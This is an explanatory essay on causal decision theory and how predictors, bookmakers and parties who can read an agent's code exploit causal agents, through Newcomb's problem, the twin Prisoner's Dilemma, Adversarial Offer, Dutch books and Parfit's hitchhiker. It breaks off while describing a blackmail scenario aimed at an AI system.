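# How causal decision theory agents can be exploited by predictors and by parties who can read their code

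## Causal decision theory, predictors and readable agents

According to causal decision theory, a rational agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, treating everything the act cannot affect as fixed. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle about a reliable predictor, and it became the standard theory in academic work. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) find the same reasoning under other names in statistics, economics and game theory.

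Causal decision theory agrees with common sense in most choices. Problems arise when another party predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction before the agent chooses. Because the prediction has already been made, an agent that follows the theory (a causal agent) treats it as fixed, even if the predictor made it by studying how that agent reasons. Critics argue that this lets other people take money from causal agents. Defenders answer that an agent can choose rationally and still do badly against someone who has set out to punish rational choices.

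In this debate, a predictor is any party that forecasts an agent's choice better than chance and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. Humans often predict one another with middling success, but software is more exposed to prediction. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) notes that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves, whereas other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code or model weights.

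### Three rules for choosing

Decision theorists score an act by its expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. These probabilities have to depend on the act somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study.

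But a probability can depend on an event in more than one way. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. The result is evidence that the next toss will come up heads too, though it does nothing to make that happen. Should an agent care about what its act is evidence for, or only about what its act brings about? The main decision theories differ on exactly this. Write a for an act, s for a possible state of the world, and U(a, s) for the value of doing a in state s. Each rule picks the act with the highest total:

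- Causal decision theory: Σ P(s | do(act = a)) × U(a, s)
- Evidential decision theory: Σ P(s | act = a) × U(a, s)
- Logical decision theory: Σ P(s | do(output of the agent's algorithm = a)) × U(a, s)

The evidential rule uses ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely the state is given that the agent did a. An evidential agent picks the act it would most like to learn it had done.

The "do" in the causal rule comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To evaluate do(act = a), the agent supposes that its act is set to a from outside. It then recalculates the act's effects and holds everything else fixed, including the earlier facts that would normally have led to that act. The calculation therefore ignores any correlation that does not run through the act's effects. The philosopher David Lewis had an older version, Σ P(K) × U(K and a), in which each K is a complete hypothesis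 about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. Lewis's formula shows more clearly what is held fixed, because P(K) is the same whichever act the agent considers.

Logical decision theory is a family of newer proposals, of which functional decision theory is the best known. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) explains the idea with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone types 6288 + 1048 into each and both work, both show 7336, even though neither affects the other. An agent's way of deciding is also a computation, and a copy of the agent, or a predictor's accurate model of it, carries out the same computation. An agent that follows logical decision theory therefore chooses the output that would be best if every instance of the computation produced it.

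This third formula is less well founded than the other two. Statisticians have methods for inferring causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for working out what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output from the one it actually gives, which is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct map of these dependencies, and they call the missing method perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

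### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that split the first two camps, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor that has been right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this.

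| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal agent assigns some probability p to the opaque box being full. Its choice cannot change the contents, so it uses the same p to evaluate both options. One-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000p. Two-boxing has an expected value of $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p) = $1,000,000p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both boxes.

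A causal agent that knows how it reasons can see that the predictor probably foresaw two-boxing, so it will put p, the probability that the opaque box contains $1 million, at around 0.01. It then values two-boxing at $11,000 and one-boxing at $10,000, so it takes both boxes. On average, it gets the $11,000 it expected.

An evidential agent treats the probability that the box is full as dependent on its choice. If it one-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it two-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. It therefore one-boxes. A logical agent gets the same figures by reasoning about its algorithm's output. It supposes, for example, that the algorithm outputs "one box" and works out that a competent model of the algorithm would have produced the same answer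 99 times in 100.

Since the evidential and logical rules agree here, it takes other cases to tell them apart. Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion, an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. A simple evidential agent refuses to smoke, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. Causal and logical agents both smoke: the lesion is not modelling anyone's decision, so nothing about it hangs on what the agent's algorithm outputs. (Some evidentialists reply that an agent who notices its own craving already has the bad news, and may as well smoke. That defence tends to turn them into two-boxers as well.)

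In a second test, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An evidential agent that sees the million can learn nothing more from its own choice, so it takes both boxes, as a causal agent does. A functional agent still takes only the second box. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this choice to updatelessness, which means the agent picks the best overall rule for responding to what it might see, without first narrowing its calculation to what it has seen.

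### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

Newcomb's predictor can look like a contrivance. A plainer case with the same structure needs only two copies of one program. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein give the payoffs as follows, with the agent's own payoff first:

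| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players are identical deterministic programs that play once, cannot communicate, and know they are copies of each other. Let p be the probability a causal agent gives to its twin cooperating. Cooperation is worth 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p to the agent, and defection is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defection is worth one point more whatever p is, so both agents defect and get 1 each. Two evidential or two logical agents would compare only the outcomes in which the copies match, and would cooperate because each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

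Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is a version of Newcomb's problem. The twin's cooperation corresponds to the million dollars in the opaque box, and the extra point from defecting to the visible $1,000. Problems in which the outcome depends on a prediction of the act or on a copy of the agent, as well as on the act's effects, are called Newcomb-like problems.

Soares and Fallenstein object that the causal agent's calculation gives weight to outcomes that cannot occur, since identical deterministic programs always make the same choice. Most causal theorists see nothing wrong with defecting, because cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate but does not cause it to. The two sides may be answering slightly different questions. They agree that a programmer who can alter one copy after the copying does best to make it defect. But a programmer who writes the code before it is copied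 does best to write a program that cooperates with its twin.

### Three ways to know what an agent will do

Predictors come by their knowledge in different ways, and the differences matter for what an agent can do about it.

The most familiar way to predict an agent is to forecast from its past behaviour. Nozick's predictor earns trust through a record of correct predictions about the agent and about other people, many of them similar to the agent. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) mentions a cruder predictor that already exists, an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in people's earlier moves. By October 2020, after a reported 2.2 million rounds, it had won 61% more rounds than it had lost.

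A predictor can have a good record without tracking the agent's reasoning. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a predictor that relies on traits such as age, sex and education. It could be very accurate in a population where those traits correlate with people's choices, and still fail to detect that one person had switched from two-boxing to one-boxing. That person would gain nothing by switching and would lose $1,000. A predictor that detects the reasoning itself, for example from brain activity, would change its forecast. Newcomb's problem has its usual force only with this second kind of predictor.

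A counterparty can also read the agent's code. Open-source game theory studies such players, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes as committing to programs that can condition their actions on their opponents' programs. Some programs only check for an exact match. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a program that cooperates only with opponents whose source code is byte-for-byte identical to its own, and contrasts it with one that looks for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. Unfamiliar code can be hard to analyse. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), entrants in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament received each other's source code, but analysing it proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it.

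The remaining way to predict an agent is to run a copy and see what it does, which requires no understanding of the code. The organisers of a successor tournament let entrants simulate their opponents in this way instead. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) covers the case in which one player can simulate the other at a cost. The standard example is a game of trust in which Bob's robot offers Alice an investment. If she walks away, both get nothing. If she trusts the robot and it behaves well, both get 20, but if it cheats, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Alice can run the robot first to find out whether it would cheat.

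A readable agent is one whose code or decision procedure another party can inspect or run. If the agent is deterministic, anyone who has its code and knows what inputs it will receive can predict it perfectly by running a copy, which will make the same choice as the original, like the twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agent randomises, the prediction depends on whether the simulator can also predict the agent's source of randomness. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) distinguishes these two cases. A simulator that can predict the randomness learns the agent's actual move, while one that cannot learns only the probability of each move.

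### How accurate a predictor has to be

Newcomb-like problems don't need a near-infallible predictor, though examples with perfect copies and 99% records have encouraged that idea. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right with probability q, whichever way the agent chooses. People who take one box average 1,000,000q, and people who take both average 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q). These are equal at q = 0.5005, so one-boxers come out richer on average against any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

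The threshold is low because the prize that depends on the prediction is a thousand times the prize that does not. Sjölander reaches the same conclusion by asking how a whole population would fare if someone could set its decision theory. Causal agents do better than evidential ones only if switching theories changes the chance of a two-boxing prediction by less than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that ratio is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point.

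The threshold depends on the payoffs. In a twin Prisoner's Dilemma where the opponent only roughly resembles the agent and makes the same choice with probability q, cooperators average 2q and defectors average q + 3(1 − q), so cooperators do better when q exceeds three quarters. At 90%, the figure Soares and Fallenstein use, the averages are 1.8 and 1.2. They add that an AI system could easily end up in such a game with its own programmers, who know well how it works but can't predict everything it will do.

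None of this changes a causal agent's choice, because its calculation gives the same result at every level of accuracy. But it does mean that we can't dismiss the problem merely because perfect prediction is impossible. A party who sets the stakes needs even less accuracy. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a two-box betting scheme in which a seller who predicts any better than a coin toss can adjust the prizes to profit from a causal buyer, at least if the buyer can't randomise in a way the seller is unable to predict.

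### Three grades of losing

People on both sides say that causal agents "lose" to predictors, but they use the word for at least three different things.

The mildest is ending up poorer than other agents, as in Newcomb's problem, where the causal agent averages $11,000 and the one-boxer $990,000. The causal agent still leaves at least $1,000 richer than it arrived, and, as Oesterheld and Conitzer note, one that expects the opaque box to be empty would refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play. Doing worse than another agent doesn't always count against a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that always picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor that rewards exactly the agents that decide this way. Every sensible theory does worse than the alphabet rule there. The "why aren't you rich?" dispute is mainly about whether Newcomb's problem is rigged in a similar way.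 Yudkowsky and Soares think it is not, because the payout depends only on which act the predictor expects, not on how the agent chooses it.

It is more serious for an agent to accept an expected loss when it could have declined the deal and kept what it had. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a loss voluntary, and they argue that the difference matters in practice. Newcomb's predictor gives away money and gets none back, so hardly anyone will ever meet one. But a scheme that produces voluntary losses makes money for whoever runs it, which gives people a reason to look for causal agents.

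A causal agent buys into such a scheme because it expects a profit when it treats the prediction as fixed. The expected loss appears when someone calculates the average using the probability of the prediction given the act, and causal decision theorists and their critics disagree about which probabilities to use.

A guaranteed loss avoids this difficulty, because the agent ends up poorer however the uncertain facts turn out. The usual example is a Dutch book, a set of offers that the agent finds acceptable when each is made but that together guarantee it a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer find Dutch books more convincing for this reason. When the offers come one after another, however, someone can admit the guaranteed loss and still deny that the agent did anything irrational, on the view that an agent never directly controls a whole sequence of choices and that the sequence is rational if each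 choice in it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view as common.

The dispute is over which of these grades of loss counts against a theory of rational choice. Yudkowsky and Soares set the lowest bar. They think a theory is in trouble if its followers predictably end up with less than they could have had. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz grants that most two-boxers leave with $1,000 while almost all one-boxers leave with $1 million, but he still calls two-boxing the rational choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that comparing payoffs has not settled the argument. They argue instead from expected and certain losses that a causal agent could have avoided by declining to trade.

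## The view that a predictor can take money from a causal agent

Oesterheld and Conitzer designed their two-box betting scheme to show a causal agent voluntarily accepting a loss, and they call it a devastating counterexample to orthodox causal decision theory.

### Adversarial Offer

In the scenario, called Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two closed boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy B1, only B2 contains money, and if she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes do. She is right 75% of the time, and both of them know this. The buyer cares only about his average winnings, and he has no coin or other randomising device whose result she can't predict.

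His profit depends on his choice and on her prediction:

| | Seller expected B1 | Seller expected B2 | Seller expected no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A causal buyer treats the prediction as fixed. Let p1, p2 and p0 be the probabilities he gives to the seller having predicted that he would buy B1, B2 or neither, before he takes his own choice as evidence about the prediction. B1 contains money unless the seller predicted he would buy it, so its chance of being full is p0 + p2. The chance for B2 is p0 + p1. These two chances add up to 2p0 + p1 + p2, which equals 1 + p0 because the three probabilities sum to 1.

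Whatever the buyer thinks the seller predicted, his probabilities that each box holds $3 add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 50% or higher. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so he expects a profit of at least 50 cents from buying it, compared with zero if he buys nothing.

The seller calculates differently. When the buyer picks a box, there is a 75% chance that she predicted the choice and left that box empty. She pays out $3 in the other 25% of cases, an average of 75 cents per sale, so she keeps 25 cents of each dollar. An evidential buyer would agree with her figures and decline, as would buyers who follow the other theories that recommend one-boxing.

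The causal buyer judges the seller's accuracy correctly. Once he has paid, he too thinks that his box is empty with probability 0.75, and he regrets the purchase. He can foresee this regret, but that doesn't help him choose, because the more he leans towards B1, the better B2 looks, and vice versa.

Oesterheld and Conitzer note that philosophers had already described similar puzzles in which the agent doesn't lose money. The closest is the Frustrater, by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. An agent can take an envelope with $40 in it or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. A hostile predictor has put all $100 in one box if she expected the agent to take the other, and $50 in each if she expected the agent to take the envelope. Spencer and Wells think that taking the envelope is rational and that causal decision theory can't recommend it.

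Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, answers that it can, if the agent dislikes risk. He uses Lara Buchak's formula, which starts from an option's worst outcome and gives the chance of anything better a weight lower than its probability. In his example, the weight is the square of the probability.

The same formula applies to Adversarial Offer. A buyer who thinks each box has a 50% chance of being full would give the $3 a weight of only 0.25, which makes the box worth 75 cents to him, so he would keep his dollar. He would buy if the prize were above $4, but the seller can profit from offering that much only if she predicts correctly more than 75% of the time. A seller who is right 90% of the time can offer $5 and still keep 50 cents per sale on average. Risk aversion therefore makes the buyer harder to exploit but doesn't fully protect him.

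### How little accuracy the seller needs

A risk-neutral buyer does not resist in this way. Suppose the seller predicts correctly with probability 1/2 + e, where e is her edge over a coin toss, and puts a prize of X dollars in each box she expects him not to buy. The buyer will always value at least one box above its price if X/2 is greater than $1. The seller pays out on a fraction 1/2 − e of her sales, so she makes money on average if (1/2 − e) × X is less than $1. Both conditions hold for any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2e).

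At 75% accuracy, the prize can be anything between $2 and $4. At 55% accuracy, e is 0.05 and the upper limit falls to about $2.22. If the seller sets the prize at $2.10, the buyer values at least one box at $1.05 or more, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents. The seller pays out in 45% of sales, at an average cost of 94.5 cents per sale. This leaves her an average profit of 5.5 cents a sale, or about $55 over a thousand sales. Lowering the prize towards $2 would raise her average profit towards 10 cents a sale.

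Even if she chose which box to fill at random, she would be right half the time about someone who is certain to buy, so only her accuracy above 50% matters. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives an everyday version, in which someone offers to play rock-paper-scissors and will pay you $6 if you win but take $5 if you lose. You know from experience that this person beats you 40% of the time and that you win 30%, so on average you lose 20 cents a game.

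A causal player would accept. Whatever the opponent plays, one of the player's three moves wins $6, another loses $5 and the third ties, so the three are worth 33 cents on average. The best of them must therefore be worth at least 33 cents, whatever the player believes about the opponent's next move.

Some defenders of causal decision theory accept that useful prediction is possible. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues that someone could set up a real Newcomb's problem with present-day technology by using statistical patterns in who takes one box. He thinks the right choice would be to take both. It is less clear that such patterns would help the seller in Adversarial Offer. People who take one box may well differ from people who take two in their education or habits of thought, but a buyer has no lasting reason to prefer B1 to B2, and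 he has some reason to avoid whichever box he thinks the seller expects him to choose.

Causal agents can also lose money as a group even if nobody predicts their choices. A commenter on *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, a question posted online by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, proposes a game in which each member of a large group answers "Sensible", which pays $1, or "Exceptional", which pays nothing. The organiser then takes $2 from everyone who gave the majority answer and pays $2 to everyone else. If an agent gives probability q to a "Sensible" majority and ignores its own effect on the vote, it values the two answers at 3 − 4q and 4q − 2 dollars. Whatever q is, it values the better answer at 50 cents or more. But agents that reason alike will tend to answer alike, and if they all answer "Sensible", they each lose $1. The commenter admits that after many rounds the answers may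 drift towards an even split, and the organiser would then stop making money.

### Paying to avoid the offer

Adversarial Offer produces an expected loss, and the two sides disagree about how to calculate expectations. A seller who predicted perfectly would avoid this dispute, because every box she sold would be empty and the buyer would lose $1 for certain. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted to get a certain loss from an imperfect seller. One idea was to sell the buyer a box, then exploit his regret by charging a small fee to take it back. But a buyer who knows the rules may foresee returning the box and never buy it, so they put the extra decision before the purchase.

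In the two-day version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday, on the same terms as before. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She doesn't try to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to a particular choice on Tuesday.

The buyer could turn down both offers and lose nothing. But on Monday he knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, though perhaps not which one. Since he isn't making Tuesday's choice yet, he forecasts it as he would forecast anyone else's, and concludes that the box he buys will probably be empty. He expects to lose 25 cents. Losing 20 cents is better, so he pays that amount and is 20 cents poorer whatever the boxes contain.

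The buyer loses money on Monday because of how he will reason on Tuesday. Someone who reasoned evidentially on Monday, but knew he would reason causally on Tuesday, would also pay the 20-cent fee. The seller hopes he won't, because she makes more on average from Tuesday's sale than from the fee. If the buyer instead reasoned causally on Monday and evidentially on Tuesday, he would foresee declining the boxes and keep his 20 cents.

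One might object that this isn't a proper Dutch book, since the bookmaker in a Dutch book isn't supposed to know more than the victim. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a third party could make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to the seller closed. The seller would then know no more about the contents than the buyer, and the buyer would still pay.

A causal decision theorist might also say that agents often have good reason to change their minds. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on a brain scan. Before the scan, a causal agent would pay to commit to one-boxing, because the commitment could still affect what goes into the opaque box. After the scan, it takes both boxes. Evidential agents also change their minds when both boxes are transparent. Before they look, they would pay to commit to leaving the $1,000, but once they see the $1 million, they want both boxes.

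In each of these cases, an event explains the change. The causal agent loses its influence over the box when the scan takes place, and the evidential agent's choice stops being evidence about the box when the agent sees inside. No such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, before either decision, and the buyer learns nothing new overnight. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, the only difference is that the buyer evaluates a choice one way in advance and another way when making it. This is the most telling part of their argument, because the usual defence of the causal agent's behaviour in Newcomb's problem doesn't apply to it.

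Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the premise about Tuesday. He thinks a buyer should judge the boxes by the probabilities the buyer holds at the moment of choice, after taking his own leanings into account. Under that version of causal decision theory, buying a box is not rational, so the theory never permits the series of acts that leads to a certain loss. Schwarz accepts that someone who expects to buy a box anyway may reasonably pay the fee.

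Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two other repairs. In one, the buyer follows on Tuesday the plan he would have chosen on Monday. Refusing both offers is 20 cents better than paying the fee, so he would refuse both and avoid the certain loss. But this repair doesn't help with the original one-day offer, because no earlier decision precedes it. It can also make trivial decisions matter. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has its brain scanned on Friday and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If it follows the plan it would have made on Thursday, it takes one box. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would come after the scan, and it would take both boxes.

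The other repair lets the buyer hold several sets of probabilities, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is. He judges each option by the set that makes it look worst, so both B1 and B2 look like bad purchases and he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is worth $1,000 more on every set. This repair requires him to reject a principle some philosophers hold, that a rational agent should always accept one of two opposite bets. Buying B1 and buying B2 are roughly opposite bets, since whenever one box is empty the other is full.

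### Demski's more general Dutch book

Demski argues that a bookmaker can profit from any difference between an act's conditional expectation (its value under the evidential rule) and its causal expectation (its value under the causal rule), provided the agent might perform that act. Demski's Dutch book doesn't depend on a hostile seller or a particular set of boxes.

In Newcomb's problem, for example, suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance it will take only the opaque box. The agent then gives the box a 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108 chance of being full. Its causal expectation for one-boxing is therefore $108,000, while its expectation conditional on one-boxing is $990,000.

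Just before the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers it a contract that applies only if it takes one box. If it does, the bookmaker pays the agent the amount by which the agent's winnings exceed $108,000, or the agent pays the shortfall if they are lower. Since the agent isn't choosing yet, it values the contract with ordinary conditional probabilities. It sees a 10% chance of an average gain of $882,000, which makes the contract worth $88,200 to it, so the agent buys it for $200.

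Then, as the agent makes its choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $100. The agent now evaluates its options causally: if it takes both boxes, the contract is void, and if it takes one, its causal expectation is exactly $108,000, so the contract is worth nothing on average. Selling looks better in both cases, so the agent sells and has lost $100.

In general, the contract is worth the probability of the act times the gap between the two expectations. The bookmaker sells it for any smaller amount and buys it back for half of what the agent paid. If the conditional expectation is the lower one, the bookmaker reverses the direction of the payments. The bookmaker needs only the two expectations and the probability of the act, which the agent also knows, and doesn't need to predict what the agent will do.

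The argument assumes that the bets don't affect the rest of the problem, so buying the contract must not change how likely the agent is to take one box, or what it expects to happen if it does. A commenter objected that the agent should ask how likely it is to one-box given that it has bought the contract, since a bet on your own behaviour can give you a reason to change it. Demski responds by shrinking the contract, perhaps to a thousandth of its size, until it is too small to affect the decision. He points out that ordinary Dutch book arguments also treat bets as independent of everything else, but concedes that his answer isn't completely convincing.

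Another critic, responding to an earlier version, described an agent that slightly prefers the left of two paths and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had disrupted its circuits. A large enough bet could make the right path the better option, so going right would no longer be a sign of a cosmic ray, and the gap the bookmaker meant to exploit would close. Demski again replied by making the bets smaller, this time about a millionth of a unit of utility.

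The bookmaker can profit only if the agent is unsure of its own choice, and it isn't clear why the agent would be. An agent that is certain it will take both boxes won't pay anything for a contract on one-boxing, and the bookmaker can take less as one-boxing becomes less likely. Demski thinks realistic agents rarely know for certain what they will do. But suppose the agent is unsure only because it always aims for the option it thinks best and occasionally does something else by accident. It can sell the contract as part of its plan to take both boxes, because the contract is worthless if the plan succeeds. It has no reason to sell in the cases where it one-boxes by accident, which are the cases that gave the contract its value, so it doesn't suffer a certain loss.

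Demski accepts that this agent might escape. He replies that a decision theory is meant to advise every agent, including those that don't always follow it, and that causal decision theory would still advise some of them to make the losing trades. Whether that counts as a Dutch book depends on whether one judges the theory's advice or the behaviour of a program built to follow it. Adversarial Offer avoids this difficulty because its derivation uses only the buyer's beliefs about what the seller did yesterday, so the buyer needn't assign any probability to his own choice.

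Demski concludes that the two expectations ought to agree for any act the agent has a real chance of performing, which is a weaker claim than that everyone should adopt evidential decision theory. He uses "causal" broadly, for any method of working out what would happen if the agent acted differently, so his argument applies equally to logical decision theories.

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) describes another way to guarantee that a causal agent loses money, using the Sleeping Beauty problem. A coin toss decides whether a woman wakes once or twice during an experiment, and a drug erases her memory of any earlier waking. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed on the side that wakes her once. "Thirders" answer one third and "halfers" answer one half. The paper gives a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, against causal agents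 who are thirders. An earlier Dutch book works against causal agents who are halfers, so causal agents can be exploited whichever answer they give. The paper attributes the thirders' loss to causal decision theory letting outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence its choice, which is close to Soares and Fallenstein's complaint about the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. But evidential thirders also face a Dutch book in this setting, so the vulnerability isn't unique to causal reasoning.

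### Why a voluntary loss gives others an incentive

When others can profit from a causal agent's losses, the agent's chance of meeting a predictor depends on how many people notice the opportunity and how much they can make from it. Someone who believes that one-boxing is rational might still follow causal decision theory in daily life because hardly anyone will ever meet Newcomb's predictor, but this reasoning assumes that the chance is fixed.

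In Adversarial Offer, a seller who predicts the buyer's choice correctly 75% of the time keeps, on average, a quarter of what a causal buyer spends on her boxes, even if she multiplies all the amounts by a million. She would expect to profit whether she followed causal or evidential decision theory.

The seller's incentive depends on the profit left after she pays for her predictions. If her predictions are 55% accurate and the prize is $2.10, she needs over 18,000 sales at $1 each, or much larger stakes, to recover $1,000 spent studying one buyer. An agent whose code she can read is cheaper to exploit. If the program is deterministic, she can run a copy to find out which box it will buy and leave that box empty every time. The same prediction works for every other copy that faces the same inputs. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a money pump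 of this kind, in which the predictor can read the agent's source code and the agent plays voluntarily because it expects to gain.

Oesterheld and Conitzer are not persuaded by the reply that causal decision theory was never meant for cases where a predictor anticipates the agent's choice. They say that even if this were true, people would still want a theory that helps predictable agents choose well, including AI systems that run as computer programs.

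Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, independently described a scenario much like Adversarial Offer in which the agent can play repeatedly. The agent says "zero" or "one", or leaves. If its answer matches the predictor's forecast, it loses 1 unit of utility and faces the same choice again. If the answer doesn't match, it gains 3 and the game ends. A causal agent always thinks that at least one of the two answers has at least a 50% chance of not matching, so it expects to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 by playing. It therefore keeps playing, even though it loses almost every round against a near-perfect predictor.

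According to Armstrong, the agent can learn that the predictor forecasts other agents very well, but can never apply this to the choice it is making now. A critic objected that any sensible agent would notice its losses and revise its beliefs about what causes what. For example, it might suspect that the predictor cheats by changing the forecast after seeing the answer. A causal agent that believed this would stop playing, because it would think its answer causes the forecast to match. But an agent that remains convinced that the forecast doesn't depend on its answer has no reason to stop, however many times it loses.

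## The view that causal agents lose in threats, promises and bargaining

The buyer in Adversarial Offer could have kept his money by walking away from the seller, but someone who receives a threat or needs a stranger's help often can't walk away. Soares and Fallenstein, and later Yudkowsky and Soares, argue that causal agents do badly in these situations too, because anyone who knows how such an agent reasons can predict that it will pay a blackmailer and will break a promise once it has what it wanted. Other people then have good reason to blackmail it and no reason to trust it.

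In cases of threats, promises and bargaining, the other parties are looking after their own interests. This makes it harder for defenders of causal decision theory to say that those parties are out to punish rational people, as they sometimes say of Newcomb's predictor.

### A promise in the desert

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car has broken down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver a large reward for a lift home, but he can't pay until they get there. He never does anything he expects to be worse for himself, and he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away.

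Decision theorists now use a harsher version. The Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes an early example by Yudkowsky, in which both people are perfectly selfish and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist famous for reading faces. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, the traveller is dying, and the driver will take him to the city if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the traveller, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

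Suppose the traveller is a causal agent and has reached the city. He correctly believes that nothing he does now can undo the ride and that paying would only make him $1,000 poorer, so he keeps the money.

In the desert, he would willingly promise to pay. But he knows how he will reason in the city, so he knows the promise would be false. The driver doesn't need to know any decision theory to detect this. According to *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an article on the reference site Arbital, we may assume that she asks whether he has thought through what he will do and watches his face as he answers. She sees that he is lying and drives off, since she would earn nothing by taking him.

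If the driver is right 99% of the time about both kinds of traveller, one who would pay loses $10,990 on average, because he pays $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and dies in the other. One who wouldn't pay loses $990,000 on average. At these stakes, travellers who would pay do better on average if the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time and acts on what she sees.

Evidential agents die in the desert too, because the driver can predict that they wouldn't pay once they were in the city, where paying is no longer evidence of a good outcome. A logical agent pays and survives. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* explains that when such an agent thinks about keeping the money, it considers what would have happened if its algorithm had produced that decision. The driver was predicting the same decision when she watched its face, so the agent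 concludes that it would have died in the desert, even though it is now standing safely in the city.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* compares the traveller to a central bank that says it won't rescue large banks that behave irresponsibly. The central bank benefits today if people believe this. But once a large bank is failing, a rescue looks much more convenient, and the benefits of the earlier warning are in the past. Market participants can foresee this, so they may not believe the warning.

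The hitchhiker case persuades many people who are unmoved by Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and still take both boxes. They suggest that moral feeling may explain the difference, since a traveller who keeps the money is cheating someone who saved his life. If so, our sense that he ought to pay is weaker evidence against causal decision theory than it seems, because the case is supposed to be about a traveller who cares only about himself. But his death doesn't depend on anyone's moral feelings.

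### A demand for $100 million

Soares and Fallenstein describe a problem they call Counterfactual Blackmail, in which an AI system has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher gets hold of its source code, which lets him predict perfectly what it will do. He has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the system at least $150 million each. After he releases the virus, it stays dormant for a day, and it can be stopped only if the system sends him $100 million. He is very averse to risk, so he will release it only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

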